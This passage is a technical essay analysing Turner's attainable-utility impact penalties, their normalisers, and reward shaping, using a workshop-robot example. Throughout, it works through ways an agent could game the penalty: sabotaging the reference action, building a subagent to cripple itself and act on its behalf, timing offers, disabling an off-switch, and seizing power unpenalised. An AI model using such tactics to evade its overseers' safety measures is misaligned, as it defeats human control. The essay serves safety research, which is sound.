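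penalty′(s,a) / penalty′(s,mild) = c · penalty(s,a) / (c · penalty(s,mild)) = penalty(s,a) / penalty(s,mild).

For the workshop robot, let the mild action be cleaning a saw, which puts one of the ten tools out of use for one step. The auxiliary reward is 0.9 in that step and 1 afterwards, so cleaning is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.9. It loses 0.1, while cutting the plate loses 2. Cutting is therefore as large an effect as twenty cleanings, however the designer writes the auxiliary function:

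| Auxiliary reward per step | Doing nothing | Cleaning the saw | Cutting the plate | Cutting, in cleanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tools working | 10 | 9.9 | 8 | 20 |
| Percentage working | 1,000 | 990 | 800 | 20 |
| Share plus 9 | 100 | 99.9 | 98 | 20 |
| Share minus 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −2 | 20 |
| Share minus 2 | −10 | −10.1 | −12 | 20 |

The 20 is a ratio of differences on an interval scale, like the ratio of one day's rise in temperature to the next day's. It can also be expressed through a gamble. By the auxiliary function alone, cleaning the saw is as good as a 95 percent chance of doing nothing and a 5 percent chance of cutting the plate, since 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 8 = 9.9, and the ratio is 1 divided by that 5 percent.

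With several auxiliary functions, each can have its own constant b, which cancels within that function's difference, but they must all share the same scale factor c. Doubling just one function gives it more weight in both sums, which generally changes the quotient.

The proof also assumes that the task never ends. Closing the workshop for good loses 9 under the original function, which is 90 times the loss from cleaning the saw, but it loses nothing under the function that counts broken tools. Dividing by the mild action's effect doesn't remove this difference, because cleaning the saw loses 0.1 under both functions.

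Finally, the result applies to exact values, but an agent that is still learning has only estimates. With γ at 0.996, as in the grid experiments, adding 1 to every reward raises each exact value by 250. If the agent's estimates include all of that increase for one action but only 99.9 percent of it for another, the difference between the two estimates is off by 0.25, which is more than the entire effect of cleaning the saw.

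### Losses in different states

When the ninety extra tools arrive, the value of doing nothing rises from 10 to 100, but cutting the plate still loses 2 and cleaning the saw still loses 0.1. The penalty for cutting the plate stays at 20 cleanings, so the robot has no reason to wait for the delivery before cutting it. The penalty also no longer has a fixed ceiling. Wrecking every tool counts as 100 cleanings when there are ten tools and 1,000 when there are a hundred.

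Dividing by the effect of a reference action makes the coefficient harder to choose. If the normalizer is the value of doing nothing, finishing an episode always has a penalty of exactly λ, so it is easy to find settings at which the agent will finish. If the normalizer is the effect of one cleaning, an ending that brings all auxiliary value to zero counts as 100 cleanings in the small workshop and 1,000 in the large one. A coefficient that lets the robot finish in the small workshop may stop it from ever finishing in the large one.

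Turner expected ImpactUnit to adjust penalties automatically to the length of the agent's horizon. That works only if the reference action's effects last as long as those of the action it is compared with. The penalty for cleaning the saw is 0.1 at any discount factor, because cleaning affects a single step. The penalty for cutting the plate is 0.2 per step forever, which totals 2 when γ is 0.9 and 20 when γ is 0.99, so the ratio rises from 20 to 200. A reference action with a 10 percent chance of permanently ruining one tool would give a ratio of 20 at both discount factors. In this respect, making a paperclip is a better reference action than cleaning the saw, because the energy it uses is permanently lost.

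Dividing the penalty by a small unit may seem to correct for effects that a one-step comparison underestimates. One reader of *Towards a New Impact Measure* worried that an agent able to seize control at any time would incur almost no penalty for seizing it now instead of one step later. Turner replied that an extra step of optimization is a lot compared with the effect of making one paperclip.

This helps only if the agent's useful work has a smaller penalty than that extra step. In the Correction environment, under an auxiliary function that gives 1 for every step the agent is still running, disabling the off-switch has a raw penalty of 1 and reaching the goal has one of about 250. Dividing by a reference action with a penalty of 0.01 turns these into 100 and 25,000. For the reward of 1 at the goal to outweigh the penalty for reaching it, λ must be below 1/25,000, which makes the weighted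 penalty for disabling the switch less than 0.004. Dividing by the value of doing nothing gave practically the same figure. No normalizer can change the ratio between two actions' penalties in the same state.

### When the reference action has almost no effect

Suppose someone installs a better cleaning stand, so that the saw is out of use for only a hundredth of a step. The effect of cleaning is now 0.001, and dividing by it raises the penalty for cutting the plate from 20 to 2,000, although the cut ruins the same two tools. If the robot could clean the saw without taking it out of use, the divisor would be zero and the penalty undefined.

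Turner acknowledged that small denominators are usually a bad idea in a utility function but thought this one acceptable because ImpactUnit should vary with the impacts it scales. The cleaning stand is a counterexample, since it changes only the reference action. When ImpactUnit is exactly zero, Turner proposed a penalty of 1.01 on every action except the no-op. This is slightly more than the agent can gain, so the agent does nothing, and its operators can take it offline if it reports being in this mode. The same rule would also stop an agent that is certain of being shut down whatever it does, and an all-powerful agent that can reverse any effect.

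These failures make the agent too cautious. Turner went further in that direction by suggesting that ImpactUnit be the smallest non-zero impact of 50 similar actions, and then that it be the smallest such value the agent has ever calculated. Turner wanted the unit to be at most the impact of making a paperclip. But under the second rule, a single reading of 0.001 where 0.1 is normal makes every later penalty a hundred times as large, whereas a reading of exactly zero stops the agent for only one step.

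Estimation errors make low readings likely. If the true effect is 0.1 and the readings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.04, the smallest of 50 readings will usually be below 0.02, which inflates all penalties more than fivefold.

A reader objected that taking the minimum makes it much more likely that the agent can't do anything, and that an impact measure should leave it able to do something useful. The reader pointed out that a penalty of 1.01 for every action would satisfy nearly all the requirements Turner had listed. Turner agreed that this was worth avoiding, explained that the first priority had been to rule out bad outcomes, and expected that relaxing the measure safely wouldn't be too hard.

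The same reader suggested that people may understand and accept the reference action, while every other action makes them slightly more likely to switch the agent off. If shutdown brings the auxiliary value to zero, an action that raises the probability of shutdown by one percentage point adds 0.1 to the workshop robot's penalty, as much as cleaning the saw does. ImpactUnit omits such effects because it uses only the immediate penalty, but the long-term penalty for every other action includes them. Turner conceded that this might be too restrictive, but saw a possible benefit because the agent would then favour actions that people approve of.

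A designer could keep the normalized penalty from becoming huge by setting a minimum for the denominator, say 0.05. But this minimum is a fixed number, so the result would depend on the unit again. After a switch to percentages, cleaning the saw on the new stand would give a denominator of 0.1, and the same minimum would have no effect.

### Raising the unit on purpose

The agent can also make the reference action more harmful. Suppose the robot loosens the saw's blade, so that cleaning the saw would break it permanently. The saw still works as long as the robot doesn't clean it, so loosening the blade leaves the auxiliary value at 10 and has no penalty. But cleaning would now reduce that value to 9, a drop of 1 instead of 0.1, so the penalty for cutting the plate falls from 20 to 2. With λ at 0.06, cutting used to earn 1 − 0.06 × 20 = −0.2. It now earns 1 − 0.06 × 2 = 0.88, so the robot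 loosens the blade and then ruins the two tools, without ever cleaning the saw.

Turner anticipated this and proposed the same 1.01 penalty for any action that the agent expects to raise ImpactUnit. That penalty is always a sufficient deterrent in the 2018 design, because the agent's total utility can't exceed 1, but it may not be if rewards accumulate over time. With a single plate to cut, the robot gains 0.79 after one step's discounting, so the penalty deters the sabotage, but with two plates, cut one after the other, it gains 1.50 and goes ahead. The designer would have to set the penalty above the most the agent could gain in total.

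Using the smallest reading so far also protects against sabotage. If the robot has already recorded a reading of 0.1, loosening the blade later doesn't raise the unit. The robot can still benefit from keeping the unit from falling, for instance by refusing delivery of the better cleaning stand. The 1.01 rule would cover this too, provided the agent compares its action with doing nothing.

The reader who had asked for a useful agent also asked how to tell which actions are expected to raise the unit. Turner suggested counting any action that strictly increases the expected penalty of the reference action. The reader replied that this would probably rule out half of all actions, a serious problem if the agent has only a few small ones to choose from. Turner called this "a great point" and offered no fix. The arithmetic behind the objection seems right to me, because almost anything an agent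 does will move such a small number slightly up or down.

A tolerance would spare most harmless actions, but a patient agent could exploit it. If each action may raise the unit by 1 percent, 232 actions can raise it tenfold, enough for the robot to get from 20 to 2. Combining the tolerance with the smallest reading so far would prevent this, but it would also make low readings permanent again.

Turner also proposed a safeguard called intent verification, which applies the 1.01 penalty to any action that doesn't make the agent's own goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Loosening the blade doesn't help cut plates, so this filter would catch it. It would miss an action that both advances the task and raises the unit, such as clearing the workbench by leaving the saw where cleaning would knock it to the floor.

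Another reader argued that the filter would also block useful work. Suppose a paperclip takes five actions to make. After the first, an agent maximizing the same goal without any penalty might seek resources or control instead of finishing the paperclip. The first action would then have contributed nothing, and the filter would reject it. Turner accepted that there would be false positives and considered how to tune the filter an open question.

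### Measuring the reference once

A designer could instead measure the effect of the mild action before deployment, in a chosen test state, and keep the result as a fixed normalizer. The agent can't change a measurement that the designer has already made, and the designer can check that it isn't close to zero. In the workshop, the two approaches give these penalties for cutting the plate:

| What happens after the first measurement | Measured at every step | Measured once |
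|---|---|---|
| Someone installs the better cleaning stand | 2,000 | 20 |
| The robot loosens the saw's blade | 2 | 20 |
| Someone changes the rewards to percentages | 20 | 2,000 |

The last row assumes nobody repeats the measurement. If the designer does, the normalizer becomes 10 and the penalty returns to 20. The penalty is therefore invariant to rescaling only if the designer repeats the measurement after each rescaling. Dividing by a stored number is the same as choosing a different λ, except that the designer can now read λ as the amount of primary reward that one cleaning is worth.

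Fixing the unit also makes the agent's plans more stable. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner proves that an agent with a constant, non-zero ImpactUnit expects to evaluate a plan later the same way it does now. For a unit that the agent keeps recalculating, Turner gives only an informal argument.

A stored measurement, however, doesn't adjust to legitimate changes in the scale of the auxiliary values. Suppose the reference action has a 10 percent chance of ruining one tool, and the designer raises γ from 0.9 to 0.99 after measuring its effect. All permanent losses become ten times as large, so the penalty for cutting the plate rises from 20 to 200, whereas a new measurement would keep it at 20. The designer also has to wait until the agent has learned the auxiliary values before taking the first measurement, because if an untrained agent starts with all its value estimates at zero,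 the reference action appears to have no effect.

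## Dividing the penalty by what inaction gives up

A reference action removes the arbitrary zero, but the designer has to choose the action and the agent can tamper with it. In 2020 Turner proposed dividing by a difference that needs no chosen action apart from the no-op:

V(s) − Q(s,∅).

This normalization divides the penalty by the value an agent loses if it does nothing for one step and then acts as well as it can. Turner called this value the disadvantage of inaction. It appears in equation 4, the fourth of five versions of the AUP reward that Turner worked out with extremely capable agents in mind.

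### From equation 1 to equation 5

Equation 1 is the penalty with a single auxiliary function, divided by the auxiliary value of doing nothing. Turner's example is a function that gives 1 for every step on which the agent is still running. It is a good proxy for power, since gathering resources and avoiding shutdown both raise its value. But a very capable agent might become far better at its own task without changing its measured prospects of survival. It could build a machine that watches its behaviour and, as soon as the agent starts pursuing survival for its own sake, holds the agent to the survival value it had before. The agent could then accumulate any amount of power without penalty.

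Equation 2 closes this loophole by replacing the auxiliary reward function with the agent's own, R. Turner's reason is the "catastrophic convergence conjecture", which holds that badly chosen goals tend to end in catastrophe because they give agents a motive to seek power. An agent seeks power to do better by its own reward function. If it is always penalized for becoming better able to do so, the motive should disappear, and no trick can separate its measured ability to pursue R from its actual ability. Turner adds that the corrected reward is R minus a penalty, so the value attainable under it can't exceed V(s), and keeping V(s) low keeps that value low too.

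Equation 2 still penalizes the agent for earning reward, because Q(s,a) includes the reward for the action itself. Equation 3 leaves that part out. If s′ is the state after action a and s″ the state after doing nothing, the raw penalty becomes

|E V(s′) − E V(s″)|,

where E stands for the expectation over chance. The agent can now collect as much reward as it likes in a single step, provided its prospects afterwards stay where inaction would have left them. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if pursuing R one step at a time is safe.

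Equation 4 divides the penalty by V(s) − Q(s,∅), whereas equations 2 and 3 divide by Q(s,∅). Because Q(s,∅) grows as the agent becomes more powerful, dividing by it gives the same gain a smaller penalty later on. Turner thought the penalty should be larger later on. On a scale where 1 is the most an agent could attain, it could probably get from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful and taking basic security precautions, while getting from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably mean taking power away from people. Ignoring discounting, equation 3 gives the first gain a ratio of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and the second a ratio of 0.09/0.9 = 0.1. Dividing by V(s) − Q(s,∅) keeps the penalty substantial even if the values hardly change.

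Equation 5 stops penalizing decreases. With an auxiliary function, they had stood for damage. With the agent's own reward, a decrease only means that the agent has passed up some of its own prospects, as any cautious policy does. The final version is

R(s,a) − λ · max(E V(s′) − E V(s″), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s,∅)).

Suppose the workshop robot has four options. It can do nothing, deliver a finished order for a reward of 3, buy a lathe that improves its prospects, or sell off stock that it will miss later. With γ at 0.9, the penalties in multiples of λ are as follows:

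| Action | Reward now | Value afterwards | Equation 2 | Equation 3 | Equation 4 | Equation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deliver the order | 3 | 10 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the lathe | 0 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Sell the stock | 2 | 8 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0 |

Doing nothing is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and delivering the order is worth 3 + 9 = 12. Equations 2 and 3 therefore divide by 9, while equations 4 and 5 divide by 3.

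With these changes, the penalty no longer serves the purpose it had in the gridworlds. Equation 5 does not penalize a robot for ruining two tools that its own reward function R ignores, because its prospects under R stay the same. One reader gave the example of an AI system rewarded for designing new viruses in a laboratory. Equation 5 would penalize it for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at the job, but not for letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic. Turner agreed that penalties based on the agent's own reward are unsuitable for preventing ordinary side effects. The aim was to stop a superintelligent agent from seizing power, on the assumption that such an agent would avoid breaking vases as long as people had power over it.

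### A flat rate for the best action

Equation 5 divides one difference of values by another, so in a task that never ends, the ratio stays the same when R becomes cR + b, though potential shaping can change it. If the workshop doubles every reward and adds 1, the ratio for buying the lathe becomes 4/6, which equals the original 2/3. The designer still has to multiply λ by c, because R is now also the primary reward.

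If the reward depends only on the state, the formula simplifies a good deal. Every action taken in s then brings the same immediate reward, R(s), which drops out of the denominator:

V(s) − Q(s,∅) = γ · (E V(s*) − E V(s″)),

where s* is the state after the best action. For the best action itself, the numerator is the same difference without the factor γ. Its ratio is therefore exactly 1/γ and its penalty λ/γ, or 1.11λ when γ is 0.9. If the best action improves on inaction by 0.001, the penalty is 1.11λ. If it improves on inaction by 1,000, the penalty is also 1.11λ.

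Every other action has a smaller ratio, so the penalty is at most λ/γ. Turner says the penalty is generally at most λ, which is nearly right for state-based rewards. When rewards depend on actions, the penalty for an investment with an initial cost can be higher. Suppose γ = 0.9, and doing nothing earns 1 now and leaves the robot's value at 10, while buying the lathe earns nothing now, raises the value to 12 and is the best action. Buying the lathe then gains the robot only 10.8 − 10 = 0.8 overall, so the ratio is 2/0.8 and the penalty is 2.5λ.

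A ceiling that ignores the stakes has an awkward consequence. Suppose the robot makes a single choice, after which its income flows without any further effort. The best action would raise its value by Δ compared with doing nothing, and the robot can also take any fraction f of that gain. It then gains γfΔ and incurs a penalty of fλ/γ, so its corrected gain is

f · (γΔ − λ/γ).

Both parts are proportional to f, so a compromise never beats both extremes. With λ at 1 and γ at 0.9, the robot refuses every improvement if Δ is below 1.23 and takes the largest one available if Δ is above it. The penalty is meant to prevent large gains in power, but it prevents small ones instead. The reader who gave the virus example had expected this kind of behaviour, with the agent either doing nothing or maximizing R, depending on λ. The reader proposed a test in which an agent can put a strawberry on a plate,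 do the same while taking over the world, or do nothing. A good penalty should lead the agent to choose the first option for some range of λ.

A flat rate per step also penalizes work most heavily when its reward comes late. Another reader compared an action that gives a reward of 1 at every step and changes nothing with a series of actions that gives a larger reward only at the end. Suppose a robot can stamp a sheet of metal at every step for a reward of 1, or repeat a three-step job that gives a reward of 5 on its last step. With γ at 0.9, three steps of stamping are worth 2.71 and one round of the job is worth 4.05. Stamping has no penalty. The first two steps of the job each have a penalty of 1.11λ, because they bring the robot closer to its reward. The last has none, because collecting the reward returns the robot to the start. After discounting, the penalties add up to 2.11λ per round,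 so the robot keeps stamping whenever λ is above about 0.63, even though the job would not increase its power in any ordinary sense.

Turner found this kind of objection persuasive. When someone asked how an agent could make paperclips if its first step towards the wire already incurred a penalty, Turner agreed that penalizing progress towards the objective was odd. About a year after publishing equation 5, Turner thought it better to penalize average gains in attainable value than gains in the agent's own attainable value.

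### Options the agent never takes

The denominator depends on the best available action even if the agent has no intention of taking it. Suppose the workshop robot earns 1 per step if it does nothing, which is worth 10, and can accept an upgrade that brings in 1.1 per step, which is worth 11. If its best action leads to a value of 12, the ratio for accepting the upgrade is

(11 − 10) / (0.9 × (12 − 10)) = 0.56.

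If its best action leads to 1,010, the ratio is

(11 − 10) / (0.9 × (1,010 − 10)) = 0.001.

The upgrade has the same effect in both cases. With λ at 100, its penalty is 56 in the first case and 0.11 in the second, while its benefit after one step of discounting is 0.9. The robot therefore accepts the upgrade only when the much larger option is also available.

The robot does not have to want the larger option. Suppose that option is a contract that pays 101 per step as long as the robot works on it at every step. V includes the contract's full value of 1,010 because V is calculated for an agent that maximizes R without any penalty. The actual robot would be penalized λ/γ = 111 on every working step, which is more than it would earn, so it never signs.

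The reader who raised this problem worried that an agent would arrange such moments by concentrating its opportunities in particular steps. The robot can do so without penalty. Suppose the contract and the upgrade both stay open indefinitely, and the upgrade would also add 0.1 per step to the income from the contract. Doing nothing then delays signing by one step, so the denominator is 90 instead of 900. The upgrade has a penalty of 1.11, and the robot declines it. Now suppose the robot first asks the customer to withdraw both offers after the next step. This request has no penalty, because the robot could still sign at the next step, and its attainable value is 910 with or without the deadline. But at the next step, doing nothing would forfeit the contract, so the denominator is 900 and the robot can accept the upgrade with a penalty of only 0.11.

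An agent can also avoid equation 5's penalty by combining a gain with a larger loss in a single action. If the robot accepts the upgrade and permanently turns down the contract in one action, it is left with 11, whereas waiting would have left it with 910. This is a decrease, so the penalty is zero. The reader's example was an agent that gives up its chance to colonize distant galaxies to gain total control over the Milky Way. If waiting would have kept the galaxies within reach, equation 5 doesn't penalize the takeover.

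Turner's first reply was that rewards can be bounded between 0 and 1. Posting as TurnTrout, Turner had also said that utility is bounded in answer to a similar worry about a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. But a bound alone doesn't stop the exploit. If we divide every reward in the example by 101, the contract gives a reward of 1 per step and everything else gives less. The ratios stay at 0.56 and 0.001, because this normalizer is unaffected by changes of unit. If we also divide λ by 101, the robot behaves exactly as before. A bound does protect against gains that are large compared with the whole range. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no value exceeds 10, so an action that gains 5 has a ratio of at least 5/(0.9 × 10) = 0.56, whatever other options the agent creates.

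Turner mainly replied that the penalty only has to leave a margin between reasonable plans and catastrophic ones. Turner had proved conditions under which λ can safely be tuned by lowering it from a high value, and suggested that equation 5 need only penalize catastrophic plans about ten times as heavily as the most impactful reasonable plan. Turner expected reasonable plans to earn at least about a fifth of the maximum return, but conceded that the outcome was unclear if they earned very little.

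The flat rate makes such a margin hard to obtain. In this theory, a plan's impact is the discounted sum of its penalties before multiplication by λ. Suppose a harmless job lasts twenty steps, each of which is the best action at the time and better than waiting. With γ at 0.9 and a state-based reward, its impact is 9.8. A takeover that needs one decisive step, after which rewards arrive without further action, has an impact of 1.1. As the designer lowers λ, the takeover may therefore well become attractive before the harmless job does.

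Turner also pointed out that designers can look for strange incentives by experiment instead of relying on intuition alone. That seems right for incentives like the customer's deadline, which a small gridworld could reproduce. Nobody appears to have run that experiment on equation 5.

### Does the total penalty diverge?

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, argued that an agent with equation 5 could not follow the best policy for R for ever. Shah assumed a deterministic environment, a state-based reward and a no-op that is never the best action. Each step along the best path then has a penalty of λ/γ, as above. Shah summed these penalties over infinitely many steps, got an infinite total for any positive λ, and concluded that the agent must prefer doing nothing for ever.

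The sum in Shah's comment discounts the rewards but not the penalties. The penalty is part of the reward that the agent maximizes, so the agent should discount it too. From the second step on, which is where Shah's sum starts, the total is

γ · λ/γ + γ² · λ/γ + γ³ · λ/γ + … = λ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = λ/(1 − γ).

This is 10λ when γ is 0.9 and 250λ when γ is 0.996. Both values are finite, so an agent can follow the best policy forever if the rewards are high enough. For example, if the best path gives a reward of 1 per step, doing nothing gives 0, γ is 0.9 and λ is 0.5, the agent keeps 1 − 0.56 = 0.44 per step, so continuing is better than doing nothing.

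A weaker version of the conclusion still holds. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and λ is greater than γ, every step on the best path has a penalty greater than its reward, so the agent would do better by standing still, however harmless the task.

Shah's broader criticism, which doesn't depend on the sum, is that the rate is the same for sweeping a floor as well as possible and for taking over a building as well as possible. One would expect a penalty on power to vary with how much power the best policy gains. Shah thought the method had more in common with satisficing (settling for a result that is good enough) or quantilization (choosing at random from the best few percent of actions), and preferred both to it because they are simpler. Shah reached a similar view through a separate derivation for a version without the normalizer.

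Turner had wanted a heavy penalty for staying close to the optimal policy, so the flat rate is partly deliberate, but it is hard to connect with power. Shah noted that an agent with perfect knowledge of a deterministic world is never better off than it expected, because its attainable value already includes everything it will do. Equation 5 shows a gain only because it compares each action with one wasted step. The size of that gain depends on how much value is lost by waiting, and dividing by the denominator then removes most of that information.

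### The off-switch test

Turner tried equation 5 on one environment, the Correction gridworld, where the agent can reach the goal only by disabling its off-switch. Turner and colleagues subtract 2 from the agent's score for doing so, and the agent does not observe this deduction. The best outcome is therefore for the agent to accept shutdown and leave the task unfinished.

The model-free agent disables the switch and completes the level when λ is at most 1 under equation 1, but only when λ is at most 0.125 under equation 5. When λ is between these values, only equation 5 produces the right behaviour in this level.

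The two thresholds come from different parts of the task. Under equation 1, the threshold comes from the penalty for ending the episode. Under equation 5, reaching the goal has no penalty, because the agent's prospects fall. Turner explains that the penalty comes instead from following the best policy for R on the way to the goal.

The flat penalty per step may explain the threshold of 0.125. With γ at 0.996, each step towards the goal has a penalty of almost exactly λ, so an agent that needs k such steps before the final one earns roughly 1 − kλ. It sets out only if λ is below about 1/k, so a threshold of 0.125 corresponds to seven or eight steps. Disabling the switch has the same penalty as crossing a square of empty floor. If this explanation is right, the agent would also refuse, at about the same value of λ, to walk to a goal at the same distance in an empty room with no switch.

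The result is therefore weak evidence about whether equation 5 makes an agent accept correction. With the same switch, a shorter route from the switch to the goal would raise the threshold, and a longer one would lower it. Running the five levels used for the original AUP together would be a better test, because it would show whether any single λ lets an agent finish harmless tasks and still accept shutdown. Turner described the experiment only as a sanity check and left open whether equation 5 leads to suitably mild policies in richer environments.

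### When inaction gives up nothing

The denominator is zero when doing nothing is already the best action. In that case, Turner has the agent do nothing. This rule is less strict than the one for a paperclip unit of zero, which penalized every action, because here the agent loses nothing by waiting.

Small denominators are also less dangerous than with a reference action. If the reward is state-based and the agent calculates both differences from the same value estimates, the ratio can't exceed 1/γ, however small the denominator. But if an estimation error makes a pointless movement look 0.0001 better than standing still, that movement gets the full penalty of λ/γ. The agent will then normally stand still, which does no harm unless the same errors hide a useful action.

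The more serious weakness is that the agent can improve what inaction leads to. In the example where inaction leads to 10, the upgrade leads to 11 and the best action leads to 12, the upgrade has a ratio of 0.56. If the robot first automates part of its work, so that doing nothing leads to 10.9, the ratio falls to 0.1/(0.9 × 1.1) = 0.10. Once everything runs automatically, the robot can stand still and collect rewards with no penalty. Turner listed the incentive to commit to permanent inaction as early as possible among the main remaining problems with equation 5.

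Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had found a way to exploit penalties of this kind by building a second agent. His post *Appendix*, on how such a "subagent" could become powerful, describes a robot that has to press a blue button at the far end of a very long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and once the robot reaches one, it can teleport anywhere from then on. An auxiliary function rewards standing on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting, so the penalty depends on how many moves the robot is from the nearest teleporter. With a strong enough penalty, the robot zigzags down the corridor so that it always stays two moves from the nearest teleporter.

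If the robot can build a subagent from nearby materials, it does that instead. Building incurs no penalty because it never changes the robot's distance from a teleporter. The robot then does nothing forever, while the subagent walks into the nearest alcove and teleports to the blue button. A penalty that counts only increases, as in equation 5, makes this even easier, because the subagent can dismantle the original robot, which then no longer has to stand idle. Turner replied that keeping the measurement tied to the agent's real power was probably "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement".

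Equation 5 blocks the corridor version of the trick, because a subagent that earns reward for the original agent raises V. Turner first argued that the agent couldn't neutralize the penalty without destroying its own ability to earn reward. Armstrong answered that the subagent only has to cripple the original agent so that all of the original agent's actions have the same result. The subagent can then maximize R itself. V(s), Q(s,a) and Q(s,∅) are then all equal, so the denominator is zero. Under the rule, the original agent then does nothing, which is what the subagent scheme requires.

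The agent still has to avoid a penalty while it builds the subagent. Armstrong's solution, based on an idea from another reader, Ofer, is to program the subagent to act differently depending on when it is finished. If it is finished on time, it restrains the original agent for one step and then starts maximizing R. If it is finished one step late, it starts maximizing R immediately.

Suppose the workshop earns 1 per step now and will earn 100 per step once the subagent is at work, which is worth 1,000. At the last step of construction, the robot can finish or pause:

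| Choice | Next step | Afterwards | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish now | the subagent holds back, reward 1 | the subagent works, worth 1,000 | 1 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 901 |
| Pause for a step | the robot finishes the subagent, reward 1 | the subagent works, worth 1,000 | 1 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 901 |

The numerator is 901 − 901 = 0, so finishing has no penalty, even though it multiplies the workshop's future income by a hundred. Armstrong assumes that building the subagent is nearly, but not quite, the best plan for R. This matters because if nothing were better than finishing, the denominator would also be zero, and the rule for zero denominators would make the robot pause. If some other action would lead to 902, the denominator is 0.9 and the robot can finish without penalty.

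In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong concluded that such behaviour arises because the penalty is defined by a search over the agent's own possible actions, not because the baseline is reset at every step. V(s) is the best result the agent could achieve, so the agent can change V(s) by restricting what it is able to do later. If the penalty depended only on states and not on this search, it would be an ordinary reward function, and the agent would have no such reason to restrict itself.

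Even then, this only partly avoids the problem, as Armstrong admits. We can also describe "the agent can no longer go south" as a new state in which going south has the same effect as some other action. An agent with an ordinary reward function never wants to restrict its future actions, but it may well want to reach a state like that.

Turner thought that a randomly chosen action might work as well as the no-op for the comparison. A reader considered whether this would defeat the subagent, which would have to cope with random behaviour from the agent that made it. The reader concluded that randomness doesn't help when there are many actions, because the agent can arrange for most of them to set the subagent to work on R.

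Another reader suggested that someone outside the agent should calculate the penalty as if the agent still had all its original abilities. That would help in the corridor if the penalty came to depend on a restriction the robot had placed on itself, but it would do little against the subagent in the workshop. The two values of 901 are equal because the subagent delays its own work by a step. Giving the robot back its freedom for that step would add only what it could earn alone during the step.

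## Comparing values at different states when the reward is reshaped

The penalty in equation 5 compares the values of two different states, the one reached by an action and the one reached by doing nothing. A constant added to every reward cancels in this comparison. But designers can also add amounts that vary by state without changing the best policy, and these don't cancel.

Suppose the designers add 4.5 to the workshop robot's reward when it buys the lathe. They then subtract 0.5 at every later step while it keeps the lathe, or 5 in the step in which it gives the lathe up. With γ at 0.9, the deductions are worth 5 from the step after the purchase and therefore 4.5 at the time of the purchase. They cancel the bonus, so the robot has exactly as much reason to buy the lathe as before. But once it owns the lathe, the value of its state is 7 instead of 12, because it has already received the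 bonus and the deductions are still to come. Doing nothing still leads to a state with a value of 10. Under equation 5, the penalty for buying the lathe therefore falls from 0.67λ to zero.

### Potential shaping

The loan is a case of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) analysed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the example, Φ is 5 in states where the robot owns the lathe and 0 elsewhere.

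Designers use shaping to speed up learning by rewarding progress towards a distant goal. Klassen (2016), in slides of the same title, recounts an example of shaping without a potential. An agent learning to ride a bicycle earned extra reward for driving towards its goal and lost nothing for driving away, so it drove in circles around its starting point. With a potential, the agent loses the extra reward it gained by approaching the goal when it drives back away.

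To see what shaping does to values, take any course of action through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the extra rewards:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) is left over, and it shrinks to nothing as long as Φ is bounded. Every course of action from s₀ therefore loses the same amount, Φ(s₀), whatever its first action. Hence

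V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) relates this to physics, where the energy needed to move through certain force fields depends only on the path's two end points.

Adding a constant to every reward is the case in which Φ has the same value k in every state. Shaping then adds γk − k to every reward, so a designer who wants to add b sets k = −b/(1 − γ), as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) note in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. This shifts the values of all states by the same amount, whereas a general Φ can shift each state's value by a different amount.

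Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that if the designer assumes nothing about how the environment works, potential shaping is the only addition to the reward that is guaranteed not to make a poor policy optimal. Jenner and colleagues proved that this still holds when the designer knows that certain moves are impossible, as long as the agent can choose among the remaining moves.

### Which penalties depend on the potential

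A difference between two values survives shaping if both belong to the same state, because Φ(s) then cancels.

| Quantity | Effect of shaping |
|---|---|
| Q(s,a) − Q(s,∅), the one-step AUP penalty | none |
| V(s) − Q(s,∅), the disadvantage of inaction | none |
| Q(s,∅), the value of doing nothing | falls by Φ(s) |
| V(s′) − V(s″), the difference in equations 3 to 5 | falls by Φ(s′) − Φ(s″) |
| Value now minus value at the start | falls by the difference in Φ between the two states |
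| Value now minus value had the agent never acted | falls by the difference in Φ between the two states |

The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* make the same point about Q(s,a) − V(s), known as the advantage of an action. Reshaping leaves a penalty divided by the effect of a mild action unchanged, since the numerator and denominator are both differences at one state. Dividing by the value of doing nothing fails differently than it does under a constant shift, which moves the denominator by the same amount in every state. A general Φ can set the denominator separately in each state, which amounts to choosing a different λ for each state.

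*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a general penalty that compares values at the current state with values at a baseline state. It covers the same three baselines as the gridworld experiments, and shaping can change the comparison with each.

To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks some time after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt, they also let both states run on without further action and average the values along the way:

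(1 − γ)(V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …)

Shaping subtracts the same weighted average of Φ. The two runs usually pass through different states, so they lose different amounts.

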